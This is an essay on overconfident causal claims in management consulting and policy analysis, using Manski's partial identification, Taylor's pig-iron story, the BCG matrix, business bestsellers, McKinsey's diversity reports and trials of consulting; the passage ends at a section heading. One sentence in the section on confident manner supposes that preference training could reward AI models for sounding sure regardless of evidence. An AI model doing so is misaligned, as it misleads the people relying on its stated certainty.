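# What the history of management consulting and policy analysis says about overconfident causal advice

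## What makes a piece of causal advice overconfident?

Much of the advice that management consultants give companies and policy analysts give governments rests on causal claims, which are claims that changing one thing will change another. If a consultant tells a retail chain that its coached store managers hit their sales targets more often, that describes only what occurs together in the chain. The consultant makes a causal claim by adding "adopt this programme and success will rise by 20 points", because this predicts what will happen if the chain acts. The prediction is overconfident if the consultant states it with more certainty than the evidence supports, even if it turns out to be right.

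Suppose half of the chain's 1,000 managers joined a coaching programme, and 60% of the joiners hit their targets, compared with 40% of the others. The 20-point gap is the effect of coaching on the joiners only if 40% of them would have hit their targets without it. Nobody observed how they would have done without it. The counterfactual is what would have happened to the same manager, firm or town under the alternative, which is no coaching for a manager who joined and coaching for one who did not. No data set contains it, however large, because each manager either joined or did not.

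### Why the people left out are a poor stand-in

The natural remedy is to estimate the missing counterfactual from the 500 other managers, but confounding can bias that estimate. A confounder is a third factor that affects both the supposed cause and the outcome, which makes them move together. For example, a manager with a well-staffed shop has time for coaching and also sells more.

Online advertising gives an idea of how large the error can be. Facebook tends to show ads to users its software predicts will respond, so the people who see an ad would often have bought more than others even without it. In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) tried to reproduce the results of 663 randomised ad experiments on the platform using only a comparison of users who had seen the ad with users who had not. They could adjust for more than 5,000 features of each user, more than most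 advertisers have. Even so, with the better of their two statistical methods, they estimated a median increase of 83% in early steps such as page views, compared with 29% in the experiments. For final steps such as purchases, they estimated 24%, compared with 5%.

The confounding often comes from selection, which happens when people end up in a programme for reasons related to how they would have fared without it. Workplace wellness programmes, which offer staff health screenings and classes, are a well-documented case. *Workplace wellness programs can generate savings* (Baicker, Cutler and Song, 2010) pooled earlier studies and found that medical costs fell by about $3.27 for every dollar spent, though it noted that more work was needed on how broadly the result applied. *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?* (Jones, Molitor and Reif, 2020) later reported a trial with 4,834 University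 of Illinois employees, which offered a programme to 3,300 of them, chosen at random, and excluded the rest.

Fifty-six percent of those with the offer completed the first stage. Their medical spending was $103.8 a month lower than that of colleagues who had the same offer and did not take it up, even after adjustment for many background characteristics. A consultant with only that comparison would have reported a saving. The estimate that used the random draw was an increase of $52.3 a month with a standard error of $59.4, so there was no detectable effect in either direction. Participants had already spent $1,384 less than non-participants in the year before the programme began. Baicker and Song themselves later ran a second randomised trial, at the retailer BJ's Wholesale Club. It also found no reduction in health care spending after 18 months, according to J-PAL's *The limited impact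 of US workplace wellness programs* (2019), a summary by a research network that specialises in such trials.

Advice can also overlook reverse causation, where the supposed outcome produces the supposed cause. Profitable firms tend to have contented staff, possibly because profit pays for raises and job security, but an adviser may conclude that contentment raises profit. A single year's figures cannot distinguish between these explanations. *Which comes first* (Schneider, Hanges and colleagues, 2003) used eight years of staff surveys and financial results from 35 companies to look for the likely order, and found stable relationships across time lags on only three of its seven attitude scales.

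### What a randomised trial settles

If the chain had chosen managers for coaching by lottery, the choice could not have depended on staffing, ambition or last year's sales. Before the coaching, the two groups would differ only by chance, and chance differences shrink as groups grow. The uncoached managers' results would then show, on average, what would have happened to the coached managers without coaching. Reverse causation would also be ruled out, because the lottery would come before the results.

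Charles Manski, an econometrician at Northwestern University, treats this as a problem of missing data. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) explains that random assignment makes the counterfactual outcomes missing at random, so the observed ones can fill in for them. His ideal experiment requires that everyone follow the assignment and that the researchers lose track of nobody. One manager's coaching must also not affect the other managers' sales, which is doubtful if neighbouring shops compete for the same customers.

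Even an ideal trial measures an effect only for the people in it. Random assignment doesn't establish external validity, which is whether the effect holds in another place or group. Allcott tested this in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, using 111 randomised trials of the company Opower's energy-saving programmes, which covered 8.6 million American households. Predictions from the first ten sites substantially overstated the effect at the next 101. Utilities in environmentally minded areas had signed up first, and their customers responded more. Utilities also began with heavy users of energy, who had more to cut. An adviser who cited the first ten trials would have seemed to have very strong evidence, but would have promised the next client too much.

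Manski (2011), in *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude*, gives further reasons for caution, mostly from drug trials. Volunteers may respond differently from the patients who will later take the drug. Unlike patients in ordinary care, they usually do not know which treatment they are getting. Trials are also short, so researchers often measure a stand-in such as cholesterol when the outcome that matters is heart attacks. A coaching pilot has similar problems when it enrols keen managers, uses the consultancy's best coaches, and measures one quarter's sales.

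### How much the coaching figures can support

Without a trial, the chain can still calculate the range of effects consistent with its figures while assuming nothing about the missing counterfactuals. If all 1,000 managers had joined, the 500 who actually did would contribute 300 successes. The other 500 might all have failed with coaching or all succeeded, so the overall success rate would be between 30% and 80%. If none had joined, the 500 who stayed out would contribute 200 successes and the actual joiners anywhere from none to 500, giving a rate between 20% and 70%. The programme's effect is the difference between these two rates, so it lies between −40 points (30 minus 70) and +60 points (80 minus 20).

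Manski published the general rule in 1990. If a share *p* of people received a treatment and a fraction *s* of them succeeded, the success rate with everyone treated lies between *sp* and *sp* + (1 − *p*). The width of this range, 1 − *p*, is the share of people whose outcome under that treatment is missing. For a yes-or-no outcome, the resulting range for the treatment's effect is always 100 percentage points wide. Ding's *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that this is half the 200 points possible without data. But the range always includes zero, so it can never establish on its own that a programme helps.

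More data of the same kind will not reduce this uncertainty. Manski (2018), in *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, distinguishes statistical imprecision, which shrinks as a sample grows, from identification problems, which remain however large the sample is. A standard analysis of the coaching figures would report 20 points, plus or minus about 6. That margin covers only statistical imprecision, but a client could easily think it covers all the uncertainty.

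Assumptions narrow the range. *More on Monotone Instrumental Variables* (Manski and Pepper, 2008) gives general formulas for several of them, and the table applies those formulas to the coaching case.

| Assumption | Success if all joined | Success if none joined | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30–80% | 20–70% | −40 to +60 |
| Joiners would do at least as well as the others, with or without coaching | 30–60% | 40–70% | −40 to +20 |
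| Coaching harms no manager's result | 50–80% | 20–50% | 0 to +60 |
| Both of the above | 50–60% | 40–50% | 0 to +20 |
| Managers joined as if by lot | 60% | 40% | +20 |

Most advisers ought to think about the second row, which assumes that the joiners are the stronger managers. In that case, at most 60% of the others would have succeeded with coaching, so coaching everyone could raise the chain's success rate to at most 60%. At least 40% of the joiners would have succeeded without coaching. The largest possible effect is therefore 20 points, which the consultant presented as the expected gain.

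The +20 could as easily be the floor. Suppose head office had sent its struggling managers for coaching, so that joiners would do no better than the others, with or without coaching. The same arithmetic then gives an effect of between +20 and +60. Choosing between these two stories requires knowing how managers came to join, which the sales figures don't show. Manski describes a real dispute with this structure, from his work with Daniel Nagin on young offenders in Utah. If judges chose sentences to minimise reoffending, the records implied that confining every offender would increase crime compared with treating them all outside institutions. If judges confined the offenders they considered higher-risk, the same records suggested that confinement would reduce crime.

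Other assumptions narrow an estimate by treating different groups as similar. In an example from Manski, the records of three clinicians, taken separately, put patients' chance of survival at 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100%. If the three groups of patients would respond alike to treatment on average, the true figure must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 50% and 60%. The added precision comes entirely from this assumption.

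Manski calls the general principle the Law of Decreasing Credibility: a conclusion is less credible when it rests on stronger assumptions. It is more a caution than a law, since it does not measure how credible any particular assumption is. An adviser who reports only the bottom row of the table is relying on the table's strongest assumption without disclosing it. Molinari's *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends reporting how much each added assumption shrinks the range, so that a client who doubts one of them can see what depends on it.

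Imbens's *Instrumental Variables* (2014) calls Manski's approach of reporting a range principled and coherent, but objects that researchers who report only the range can throw away information. Two data sets may give the same range for a whole population even though only one contains solid evidence of a benefit for the people whom an offer or rule moved into the programme. Imbens would report both the range and the estimate for that subgroup. Manski replies that the effect on the subgroup is usually not what a policymaker needs to know, and that researchers favour it because they can estimate it precisely. The Illinois estimate is of this kind, since it describes employees who took part when invited and excludes the 44% who did not. Reporting both seems right, as long as the adviser says which people the precise estimate describes.

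A client can still make a decision from a wide range. One rule that Manski favours, minimax regret, picks the option whose worst possible shortfall from the best choice is smallest. Suppose the chain must coach everyone or no one, and coaching is free. With a range of −40 to +60, it could lose at most 40 points by coaching and forgo at most 60 by declining, so under this rule it should coach. If it believes the joiners were the stronger managers, the range is −40 to +20 and it should decline. The decision depends on an assumption about the joiners that the bare claim of "20 points" would have hidden.

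### Wrong, overconfident, or confident in manner

Moore and Healy's *The trouble with overconfidence* (2008) distinguishes three kinds of overconfidence: overestimating one's own performance, overrating oneself relative to others, and excessive precision in one's beliefs. The third is the kind that matters for causal advice. It is usually tested by measuring calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches how often one is right. If a policy analyst is well calibrated, about 70% of the claims she gives a 70% probability should hold. Because calibration is measured over many claims, a single success or failure is only weak evidence about it.

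An overconfident claim can therefore be correct. If a later trial found that coaching raised success by exactly 20 points, the consultant would have been right but still overconfident, because the original figures were compatible with anything from −40 to +60. An analyst who gives a job-training scheme a 70% chance of raising employment is not necessarily overconfident if the scheme fails, because about three in ten such claims should fail.

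Advice can sound confident without being overconfident. An adviser can state flatly that the Illinois programme increased health screening, because the trial supports it. An adviser who says "it's hard to be sure" but then gives the client a single figure to budget on sounds more modest but has given worse advice. Clients notice an adviser's manner at once, while checking a causal claim may take a trial that nobody will run. This matters for AI models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which teaches them to produce answers that people are predicted to prefer. If people prefer advisers who sound sure, the training could reward a model for sounding sure whatever its evidence.

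## What did consultants and business authors claim to know about success?

Advisers have sold causal claims about business success for more than a century. Frederick Winslow Taylor, an American engineer, was among the first to make a living from them. In the 1890s he became a consulting engineer in management, a profession he pioneered, according to Invention & Technology's *Automating The Worker*. He timed workers, divided their jobs into steps, and told factory owners how much more each man could produce under what he called scientific management.

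Later firms shifted from factory work to advising executives. James McKinsey, an accounting professor at the University of Chicago, founded his firm in 1926 and advised companies on budgets and organisation. Bruce Henderson founded the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) in 1963 to advise companies on strategy, meaning which businesses to be in and how to compete. Ten years later, some of his staff left to start Bain & Company. An engineer following Taylor can time the same job under two methods in one week. Strategy advice is much harder to test, because a consultant has a limited number of companies to study and cannot rerun their histories.

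### Taylor's pig iron

Taylor's favourite proof came from Bethlehem Steel in Pennsylvania, which hired him in 1898. Labourers there carried 92-pound bars of pig iron up a plank into railway cars. Each man was expected to load 304 bars, or 12½ tons, in a ten-hour day, according to American Heritage's *Vell, Den, I Vas A High-priced Man*. Taylor decided that a strong man could load about 47 tons, and proposed to pay 62% more to anyone who did. In *Principles of Scientific Management*, Taylor (1911) described how his team selected a labourer he called Schmidt, told him when to lift and rest, and got 47½ tons a day out of him. That is about 1,150 bars, or one every 31 seconds for ten hours. Taylor answered sceptics by citing a law of fatigue that he said his experiments had revealed.

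The historians Charles Wrege and Amedeo Perroni found the original June 1899 report by James Gillespie and Hartley Wolle, who ran the loading trials at Bethlehem, and published their archival research in *Taylor's Pig-Tale* (1974). Gillespie and Wolle had taken the pace of picked men loading iron at full speed, equivalent to about 75 tons a day, and subtracted 40% for rest and delays. This was a cruder basis for the target than a law of fatigue. Schmidt was a real labourer named Henry Noll, but much of what Taylor wrote about him was embellished. *Frederick W. Taylor's 1899 pig iron observations* (Wrege and Hodgetts, 2000) returned to the primary sources and also concluded that the anecdote was wrong. Taylor had come to rely on such stories as his fame grew, because his new audiences had little interest in technical detail.

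Taylor's methods may still have raised output. But even if his story were entirely true, a factory owner could not have known from it what to expect. Taylor changed the pay, the choice of worker and the rest periods together, so nobody could tell which change mattered. He also acknowledged that only about one man in eight in the gang could keep up the pace, so the near-fourfold gain applied to a small, exceptional group.

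### The growth-share matrix

By about 1970, BCG had condensed much of its advice into a single chart. The growth-share matrix sorts a company's products by how fast their market is growing and by their share of that market relative to the leading competitor's. Products in fast-growing markets are "stars" if their share is high and "question marks" if it is low. Products in slow-growing markets are "cash cows" if their share is high and "dogs" if it is low. BCG advised companies to use cash from the cows to build up their stars and best question marks, and to avoid spending on dogs.

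This advice assumes that a larger market share makes a product more profitable. BCG reasoned that the biggest producer gains experience fastest and so has the lowest costs. But share and profit could also rise together because a good product raises both. Henderson nevertheless wrote that one such chart, with a five-year projection, was "sufficient alone to tell a company's profitability".

*Effects of Portfolio Planning Methods on Decision Making* (Armstrong and Brodie, 1994) reports experiments that tested whether the matrix could mislead people. The participants were 1,015 management students and managers in six countries. Each played an executive who wanted to maximise profits and could fund only one of two projects. One project, for a business labelled a dog, cost $1.5 million and would save $500,000 a year for ten years. The other, for a business labelled a star, cost $1.8 million and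 would earn only $1.5 million in total over the same period, so it would lose money even before counting interest.

Among participants who received a textbook description of the matrix, 63.5% chose the star, compared with 44.7% of the control group, which received no method. A third group read about net present value, which adds up future profits after discounting them for delay, and 37.1% of them chose the star. The researchers assigned people to groups at random, so the 19-point gap between the matrix and control groups is good evidence that the description made decisions worse.

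Armstrong and Brodie also reported that 87% of the people who used the matrix in their analysis chose the losing project. This is weaker evidence, because participants decided for themselves whether to use it, and those who did may already have been worse at working out profits. In a further check with small groups of middle managers, 60% of the 40 who received both the matrix and a profit-based method still chose the losing project, compared with 36% of those who received only the profit-based method. So the participants who had the matrix were probably not just following the only instruction they had.

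The experiment could not have shown the matrix helping, because the researchers had built a case in which its advice was wrong. They acknowledged this and said they had tried and failed to devise a case in which the matrix might do better. They also had no evidence on how often the matrix and a profit calculation disagree in real companies. Yet they advised managers to avoid matrix methods "under all circumstances" until someone produced contrary evidence, advice that goes well beyond what one artificial choice can support. Replying to the critic Robin Wensley in *Portfolio Planning Methods*, Brodie (1994) accepted that the study was flawed.

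Their survey of business students may reveal more about how such advice spreads. Two-thirds of the 175 respondents believed the matrix would improve decisions in some circumstances. When Armstrong and Brodie asked for evidence, most cited a textbook or an instructor, and nobody could cite empirical support.

### Three books about great companies

In 1982 two McKinsey consultants, Tom Peters and Robert Waterman, published *In Search of Excellence* to explain why some American companies did better than others. Jim Collins and Jerry Porras of Stanford followed in 1994 with *Built to Last*, and Collins published *Good to Great* in 2001. All three books were hugely popular and presented their findings as lessons managers could apply. Collins and Porras offered a "master blueprint", and Collins later compared his findings to the laws of physics.

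Phil Rosenzweig, a professor at the IMD business school in Switzerland, examined the research behind these books. The table summarises their methods as described in his *Misunderstanding the Nature of Company Performance* (2007). The later results for the first two books come from his book on the subject, as summarised by LeCompte in *A Few Notes on The Halo Effect*. Those for *Good to Great* come from Filbeck, Gorman and colleagues (2010), in *Good to great*.

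| Book | How the authors chose the companies | Main evidence | Later results |
|---|---|---|---|
| *In Search of Excellence* | 43 outstanding companies, with no comparison group | Archives, press accounts, interviews | 12 of 35 beat the S&P 500 share index in 1980–84; profitability fell at 30 |
| *Built to Last* | 18 companies with long success, each paired with a good but lesser competitor | More than 100 books and 3,000 documents | 8 of 17 beat the index in 1991–95; profitability rose at 5 |
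| *Good to Great* | 11 of 1,435 companies, with 15 years of average share returns followed by 15 far above average, each paired with a competitor | More than 6,000 articles, interviews with managers | Unexceptional compared with other benchmark lists of companies |

Peters and Waterman studied only successful companies, which is called selection on success. Suppose 100 companies bet everything on a new product, and ten do extremely well while 90 fail. Another 100 avoid big risks and do moderately well. An author who studies the ten best performers will find that they all bet boldly, and may recommend a strategy that ruined 90% of the companies that tried it. Collins and Porras knew about this problem, and joked that a study of successful companies would also find that they all have buildings. They improved on the method by adding comparison companies, but deliberately chose good performers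 for that group too, so their study still left out the failures.

Rosenzweig's main objection, the halo effect, applies to all three books. In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike identified this tendency to infer specific qualities from a general impression. In an experiment, Barry Staw gave groups that had performed about equally well false reports of how they had done. Members who were told that their group had done well remembered it as more cohesive, better at communicating and more open to change. Business journalists do much the same. They praised the technology company Cisco for its strategy and customer focus in the late 1990s, then criticised it on the same points when its share price fell, although Rosenzweig argues that the company had hardly changed.

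If reporters call a company's culture strong because its profits are high, a researcher who reads their articles will find strong cultures at profitable companies. Reading 6,000 articles instead of 60 doesn't help, since they all share the same bias. Interviews with managers have the same problem when the managers already know how the company performed. Some of Collins's data, such as executive turnover and share ownership, came from public records and probably wasn't affected by the halo effect, but much of the rest was. Rosenzweig leaves open whether strong cultures or humble leaders help companies, but he shows that the research in these books could not have settled the question.

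The companies' later results involve a different problem, regression to the mean. A group chosen for extreme results will usually be less extreme next time, because the results were partly luck, which does not carry over. Suppose that 500 strong companies each have a 60% chance of beating the market in any five-year period, and 500 weak ones have a 40% chance. After three periods, about 108 strong companies and 32 weak ones will have beaten it every time. A business author might study these 140 for their perfect record. In the next period, about 65 of the strong ones and 13 of the weak ones will beat the market, so the group's success rate will fall from 100% to 56% even though no company has become worse.

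Disappointing results afterwards therefore don't prove that an author picked the wrong companies. In this example, 77% of the 140 were strong. Rosenzweig accepts that some decline was to be expected, but he argues that such a quick and widespread one is hard to reconcile with a recipe for lasting success. Share prices support him better than profits do, at least for *In Search of Excellence*, because the deep US recession of 1981–82 hurt many other companies too. Of the eleven companies in *Good to Great*, the retailer Circuit City filed for bankruptcy in 2008, and the US government took control of the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the same year. Two failures are weak evidence about Collins's principles, but they would have surprised a manager who had read the principles as something like laws of physics.

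### McKinsey's diversity reports

In 2015 McKinsey published the first of four reports on whether companies with more diverse executives make more money. For the ethnic comparison, its researchers judged each executive's background from names and photographs, then scored each company on how evenly its executives were divided among ethnic groups. They then counted how many companies in the most diverse quarter and in the least diverse quarter had an operating profit margin above their industry's median.

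In the 2018 report, the figures were 59% for the most diverse quarter and 44% for the least. Green and Hand (2024) point out in *McKinsey's Diversity Matters/Delivers/Wins Results Revisited* that McKinsey emphasised the 33% relative difference over the 15-point gap. In McKinsey's *Diversity Matters Even More* (2023), the relative difference was 39% for both gender and ethnic diversity, which McKinsey called "the most compelling business case yet". Relative differences are easy to misread as percentage points, and even James Mackintosh, a sceptical Wall Street Journal columnist, reported the 39% that way in an article republished by To Vima.

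Mackintosh also reported that the asset manager BlackRock listed McKinsey's research first among its references for a target of 30% diversity on boards, and that the Nasdaq stock exchange cited it when applying for a rule on board diversity. Yet nobody outside McKinsey could check the research. The accounting professors Jeremiah Green and John Hand asked for the data, but McKinsey declined, citing its policies on client information. It also refused to name the companies.

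They therefore ran what they called a quasi-replication, which applied McKinsey's method to different companies. They used 497 companies that were in the S&P 500 at the end of 2019 and classified 6,931 executives from their names and photographs. Of the companies in the most diverse quarter, 54.0% had above-median profit margins, compared with 51.2% in the least diverse quarter, a difference that chance could easily produce. They also tried five other measures of performance. Of 40 overlapping tests, 37 showed no significant relationship, one showed a positive relationship and two showed a negative one.

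This failed quasi-replication does not show that diversity has no effect. Green and Hand studied only large American companies, in different years from McKinsey's first report. Their 2.8-point gap is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about −10 to +15 points. McKinsey's gap for US and Canadian companies in 2015 was 20 points, with a margin of about 20 either way if each quarter held 47 companies, as Green and Hand assume. Chance could account for the difference between the two estimates. Hand and Green's answer in an earlier summary, *Does Diversity Deliver Better Firm Financial Performance?*, was "We don't know," which still seems right.

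A more basic problem is that McKinsey measured the diversity of executive teams after the period in which it measured profits. The 2015 report compared executives in 2014 with profits from 2010 to 2013, and the main analysis in 2023 compared executives in 2022 with profits from 2017 to 2021. Executive teams change slowly, so the later team is some evidence of what the earlier one looked like. But reverse causation could explain the pattern just as well, if profitable companies have more money and attention to devote to diversity.

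McKinsey replied that it stood by its findings and had always said that they showed correlation, not causation. The reports do contain that warning, but Vivian Hunt, a co-author of all four, said in a television interview that leading companies were pursuing diversity because it was "driving real business results". The 2023 report says it is "not asserting causal links", yet in the same passage it advises companies to think of diversity and inclusion as "a lever to pull". That advice makes sense only if diversity and inclusion affect results. The report also concedes that profits might lead to diversity, but calls this unlikely because most companies transform themselves only in a crisis. It gives no figures to support this.

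McKinsey's 2023 report describes a better-timed test, which compared diversity in 2017 with financial results from 2017 to 2022. McKinsey says the correlation remained strong, but the report doesn't give the numbers. Alex Edmans, a finance professor at London Business School, criticized this omission in *Discernment matters even more* (2024). He also accused McKinsey of cherry-picking, because it ran the extra tests on ethnicity only for years that had already produced significant results. A footnote in the report suggests that this restriction affected boards rather than executive teams, so the charge may be too strong.

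Even with the numbers, this test would not show whether diversity raised profits. Profitable companies tend to stay profitable, so if high profits before 2017 had helped a company to diversify by 2017, its profits would probably have remained high afterwards whether or not diversity contributed. Edmans adds that McKinsey controlled only for industry and region, although a company's size, age or quality of governance could affect both its diversity and its profits.

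Green, Hand and their colleague Sekou Bermiss also ran a test that measured diversity before performance. They recorded the ethnic make-up of S&P 500 executive teams in five years and compared it with six measures of performance in the following financial year. Just under 4% of the 270 estimates were statistically significant, about what chance would produce. This is stronger evidence against a large, quick benefit than the quasi-replication was. It can't rule out a small benefit or one that takes several years to appear, and it doesn't address fairness or other reasons for hiring diversely. Bermiss said in Chicago Booth's *Do Diverse Leadership Teams Produce Better Performance?* that diversity has benefits that don't show up directly in a company's profits.

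### The organisational health index

Two McKinsey partners made stronger claims in *Beyond Performance 2.0*, a book about the firm's Organizational Health Index. The index uses staff surveys to score companies on nine qualities, including direction, leadership and motivation. According to the book, companies with high scores had three times the shareholder returns of companies with low scores. Edmans bought a copy to check the evidence and discussed it in *An unhealthy obsession with organisational health* (2024), on his website May Contain Lies.

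He found the halo effect again. Employees of a successful company are likely to say that it has inspiring leaders and a clear direction, so success is one of the things that most raise a company's score. The comparison of shareholder returns had no controls, so it didn't account for differences such as company size. Small companies may find it easier to agree on a direction and may also earn higher returns. Another of the book's three graphs covered only 16 refineries, all belonging to one oil company.

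The diversity reports at least warned about causation, but the partners wrote that they "felt the case for causation was well and truly closed", and that people who doubted the value of organisational health had their heads in the sand. The index may still measure something useful. McKinsey could test this by surveying staff at companies of similar size, industry and past profits, then tracking the companies and publishing how those with high and low scores performed.

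## Does hiring consultants help their clients?

A consultant can be wrong about why companies succeed and still help a client, so the flaws in the success books and in McKinsey's reports don't settle whether consulting works. In randomised trials in India and Mexico, consulting produced sizeable gains for firms that lacked basic management practices. The evidence on large companies that hire well-known strategy firms is weaker and suggests a smaller gain.

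### Trials in India and Mexico

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues published the best-known trial of consulting in 2013. They studied large Indian textile firms, averaging about 270 employees, that were unaware of many modern management practices. A major international consulting firm advised the treated plants, which improved their practices. Their productivity rose by 17%, according to *What Does Consulting Do?* (Bijnens, Jäger and Schoefer, 2025). The trial is weak evidence about what consulting would do elsewhere, because it had only 20 experimental plants, all in one industry.

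Bruhn, Karlan and Schoar (2018), in *The Impact of Consulting Services on Small and Medium Enterprises*, tested consulting on a wider range of businesses. In the Mexican state of Puebla, 432 firms with about 14 employees on average applied for subsidised advice, and 150 of them, chosen at random, were offered it. A local consultant would spend four hours a week with each firm for a year. This normally cost about $11,900, of which the firm would pay 10–30%. Only 80 firms accepted, and most of the other 70 said they could no longer afford the subsidised fee.

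To keep the comparison random, the researchers compared all 150 firms that had the offer with the 282 that did not. After a year, productivity (sales relative to staff and assets) was 0.21 standard deviations higher in the group with the offer, a difference that Bijnens and colleagues put at about 27%. The standard error was 0.11, so the result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Sales and staff numbers showed no clear change.

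Comparing only the 80 accepting firms with the control group would have been misleading. Those firms were already about 58% more productive than the control group before the advice began. By the end of the year the gap was about 69%, and a consultant could have presented all of it as the result of the advice.

The trial's most striking result is a 57% increase in staff in the years after the programme. Mexico's social security agency supplied only yearly averages for each group, covering 253 of the firms, so the researchers had just 14 numbers. They used these to estimate a gain of 5.8 employees per firm, with a standard error of 1.3. That standard error doesn't account for the very large differences between firms within each group. When those differences are included, the gap in staff numbers between the groups isn't statistically significant in any single year.

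In 2013, for example, the 89 firms offered consulting averaged 16.7 employees and the control firms averaged 10.0, but the standard deviation among the 89 was 90. A single firm with about 850 employees could produce that spread. Without that firm, the other 88 would average about seven employees, fewer than the control group. The 57% estimate may still be right, but it is far less certain than it looks in Kellogg Insight's *What a Difference a Year (with a Consultant) Makes* (2018), which repeats it without mentioning uncertainty.

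The trial's main results also changed over time. In an earlier working paper with the same title, Bruhn, Karlan and Schoar (2012) reported that sales rose by about 80% and profits and productivity by 120%, with no significant change in employment. Small firms' accounts are noisy, so even a randomised trial's results can depend heavily on how researchers analyse the data.

Not every trial has found a benefit. Bruhn and colleagues describe one with tailors in Ghana, whose results got worse at first. The tailors then went back to their old methods, and the trial found no long-run effect.

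### Strategy firms in Belgium

None of these trials involved a large company in a rich country hiring McKinsey or BCG. Bijnens and colleagues studied such clients through Belgian tax records, which show how much each business sells to every other business. Using data from 2002 to 2023, they identified the clients of the ten largest strategy and management consultancies. They left out the Big Four accounting firms, which mostly sell audit and tax services.

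They defined a consulting event as a year in which a company spent at least €50,000 on these consultancies and at least three times its average over the previous three years. The 313 companies with such an event spent, on average, about €600,000 that year, or 3% of their wage bill.

The comparison group came from companies that never hired any of the ten consultancies. The researchers weighted these companies so that, as a group, they followed the same path as the clients in the four years before the event. Over the event year and the next four, the clients' value added per worker rose by 3.6% relative to the comparison group (standard error 1.8), and their average wages rose by 2.7% (standard error 0.6). There was no detectable average effect on total factor productivity (0.6%, standard error 1.3), which measures output relative to all inputs and not just labour.

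The wage result is evidence against the view that consultants mainly move money from workers to owners. But average pay and output per worker can both rise when a company replaces less skilled staff with more skilled ones, and the data can't rule this out.

Bijnens and colleagues also warn that selection may explain part of their results. A new chief executive who plans to modernise a company might hire consultants to help, but productivity might have risen without them. A comparison group that matches the company's past cannot account for its plans. Researchers often check for selection by testing whether the two groups were already diverging before the event, but that is impossible here because the method forces their earlier paths to match. Bijnens and colleagues also declined to calculate a return on investment, which seems wise.

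They had asked 70 academics and 37 current or former consultants to forecast the results. The table compares the average forecasts with the estimates.

| Outcome over five years | Consultants' forecast | Academics' forecast | Estimate (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | +15% | +4.6% | +1.3% (3.6) |
| Revenue per worker | +10% | +3.5% | +5.8% (2.4) |
| Total factor productivity | +13% | +2.2% | +0.6% (1.3) |
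| Average wages | +2.4% | +0.5% | +2.7% (0.6) |

The consultants were much too optimistic about revenue and total factor productivity, but they forecast wages better than the academics did. The group was small, and few of them worked mainly with Belgian clients, so their forecasts may partly reflect experience with other kinds of companies.

### English hospitals and their critics

Kirkpatrick, Sturdy and colleagues reached a more negative conclusion in *The impact of management consultants on public service efficiency*. They studied about 120 hospital trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals in England's National Health Service (NHS), from 2009/10 to 2012/13. The trusts spent an average of £1.2 million a year on consultants. The researchers compared this spending with an index of each trust's costs relative to the national average for the same mix of treatments. They adjusted for the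 previous year's efficiency, the trust's size, whether it was a teaching hospital, and several other characteristics.

Trusts that spent more on consultants were less efficient. The researchers estimated the extra cost, on top of the fees, at £880 for every £100,000 of consulting, or about £10,600 a year for the average trust. However, they also estimated the effect at 0.1 points on the cost index, which is 0.1% of a trust's unit costs. The average trust spent about £325 million a year, so 0.1% would be about £325,000, far more than £880. Both the size of the association and its cause are therefore unclear.

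Consultants weren't assigned to hospitals at random. A trust might hire them because it expects a difficult merger or an expensive new computer system, either of which could raise costs anyway. The researchers tried to rule out reverse causation by adjusting for past efficiency and by showing that consulting in one year was also associated with higher costs in the next. These checks don't help much if managers can foresee problems that don't yet show in the accounts.

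The researchers also argued that their model probably left out nothing important, because it explained almost all the variation in costs. But a trust's costs last year are likely to predict this year's closely, so the model could fit well and still omit a factor that affects both consulting and costs.

In the paper, the researchers advised caution and wrote that one of their main checks was "not a sufficient finding to prove strong causality". They were much less careful in public. Andrew Sturdy said that the research had "clearly shown" that consultants were failing to improve efficiency and, in most cases, making the situation worse, according to Public Finance's *Management consultants 'make NHS less efficient'* (2018). The University of Bristol titled its press release *NHS management consultants proven to worsen a service already under pressure*. The researchers later published an open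 letter to the health secretary on the blog of the journal Policy & Politics, calling for a moratorium on external consultants until the NHS had better governance.

The study could not support these statements. Besides the problem of causation, its main analysis estimated an average across trusts, which cannot show what happened "in most cases". *Using management consultancy brings inefficiency to the NHS* (Kirkpatrick, Sturdy and Veronesi, 2018) did call for more research. Sturdy also said that the researchers could "only speculate" about what lay behind the findings, as Healthcare Leader reported, but speculating about the reasons for the harm still assumes that consultants caused it.

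The consulting industry has also overclaimed. Kirkpatrick and colleagues note that the Management Consultancies Association, the industry's main UK body, has told clients to expect £6 back for every £1 they spend, a figure based mainly on clients' own assessments. Its chief executive, Alan Leaman, responded to the hospital study by saying that many projects raise spending at first to improve results later. That is possible, and four years of data may be too few to show it, but he gave no figures.

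Consulting might really help Belgian companies and harm English hospitals. But the difference could also come entirely from which organizations hire consultants, if the Belgian companies that do so are already ambitious and the English hospitals are already heading for trouble.

### How consulting can help when its explanations are wrong

Suppose a consultant tells a shop owner that companies grow because they have clear mission statements, and also sets up proper accounts. If the accounts show which products lose money, the shop may do better and the owner may credit the mission statement. Something like this could have happened in the Mexican trial. Bruhn and colleagues described eight of the firms in detail, and six of them had worked on mission and vision statements with their consultants. Yet of the 11 management practices surveyed, only marketing and formal accounting clearly improved.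 The trial is decent evidence that the consulting helped, though it does little to show which part was responsible.

If the gains come from basic practices, that would also explain why they seem larger where management is worse. The Indian and Mexican estimates are several times as large as the Belgian one. Within Belgium, Bijnens and colleagues found larger gains in labour productivity among companies that started out less productive.

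Consultants also put pressure on their clients to act. An owner who has to meet a consultant every week may finally do things she already knew she should do. Firms in the Mexican control group received no visits, so the trial cannot show how much of the benefit came from the advice and how much came from having someone to answer to.

Clients may also be buying legitimacy for decisions they have already made. In the Belgian survey, 64% of the academics and 52% of the consultants agreed that consultants usually help managers push through tough choices by reducing resistance and lending outside approval. One consultant wrote that firms use consultants to reach agreement faster and to sell the conclusions "more convincingly to stakeholders". Sturdy similarly said that consultants in hospitals may help to "force through existing decisions", according to MiP's *Management consultants make trusts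 less efficient, study finds*.

Paying consultants for legitimacy can be worthwhile. If a company needs to close a plant and its directors can't agree, an outside report may settle the argument before losses grow. The same report could also help push through a bad decision. In both cases, the report serves its purpose once the board accepts its causal claims, whether or not they are true.

### Why one client can rarely tell

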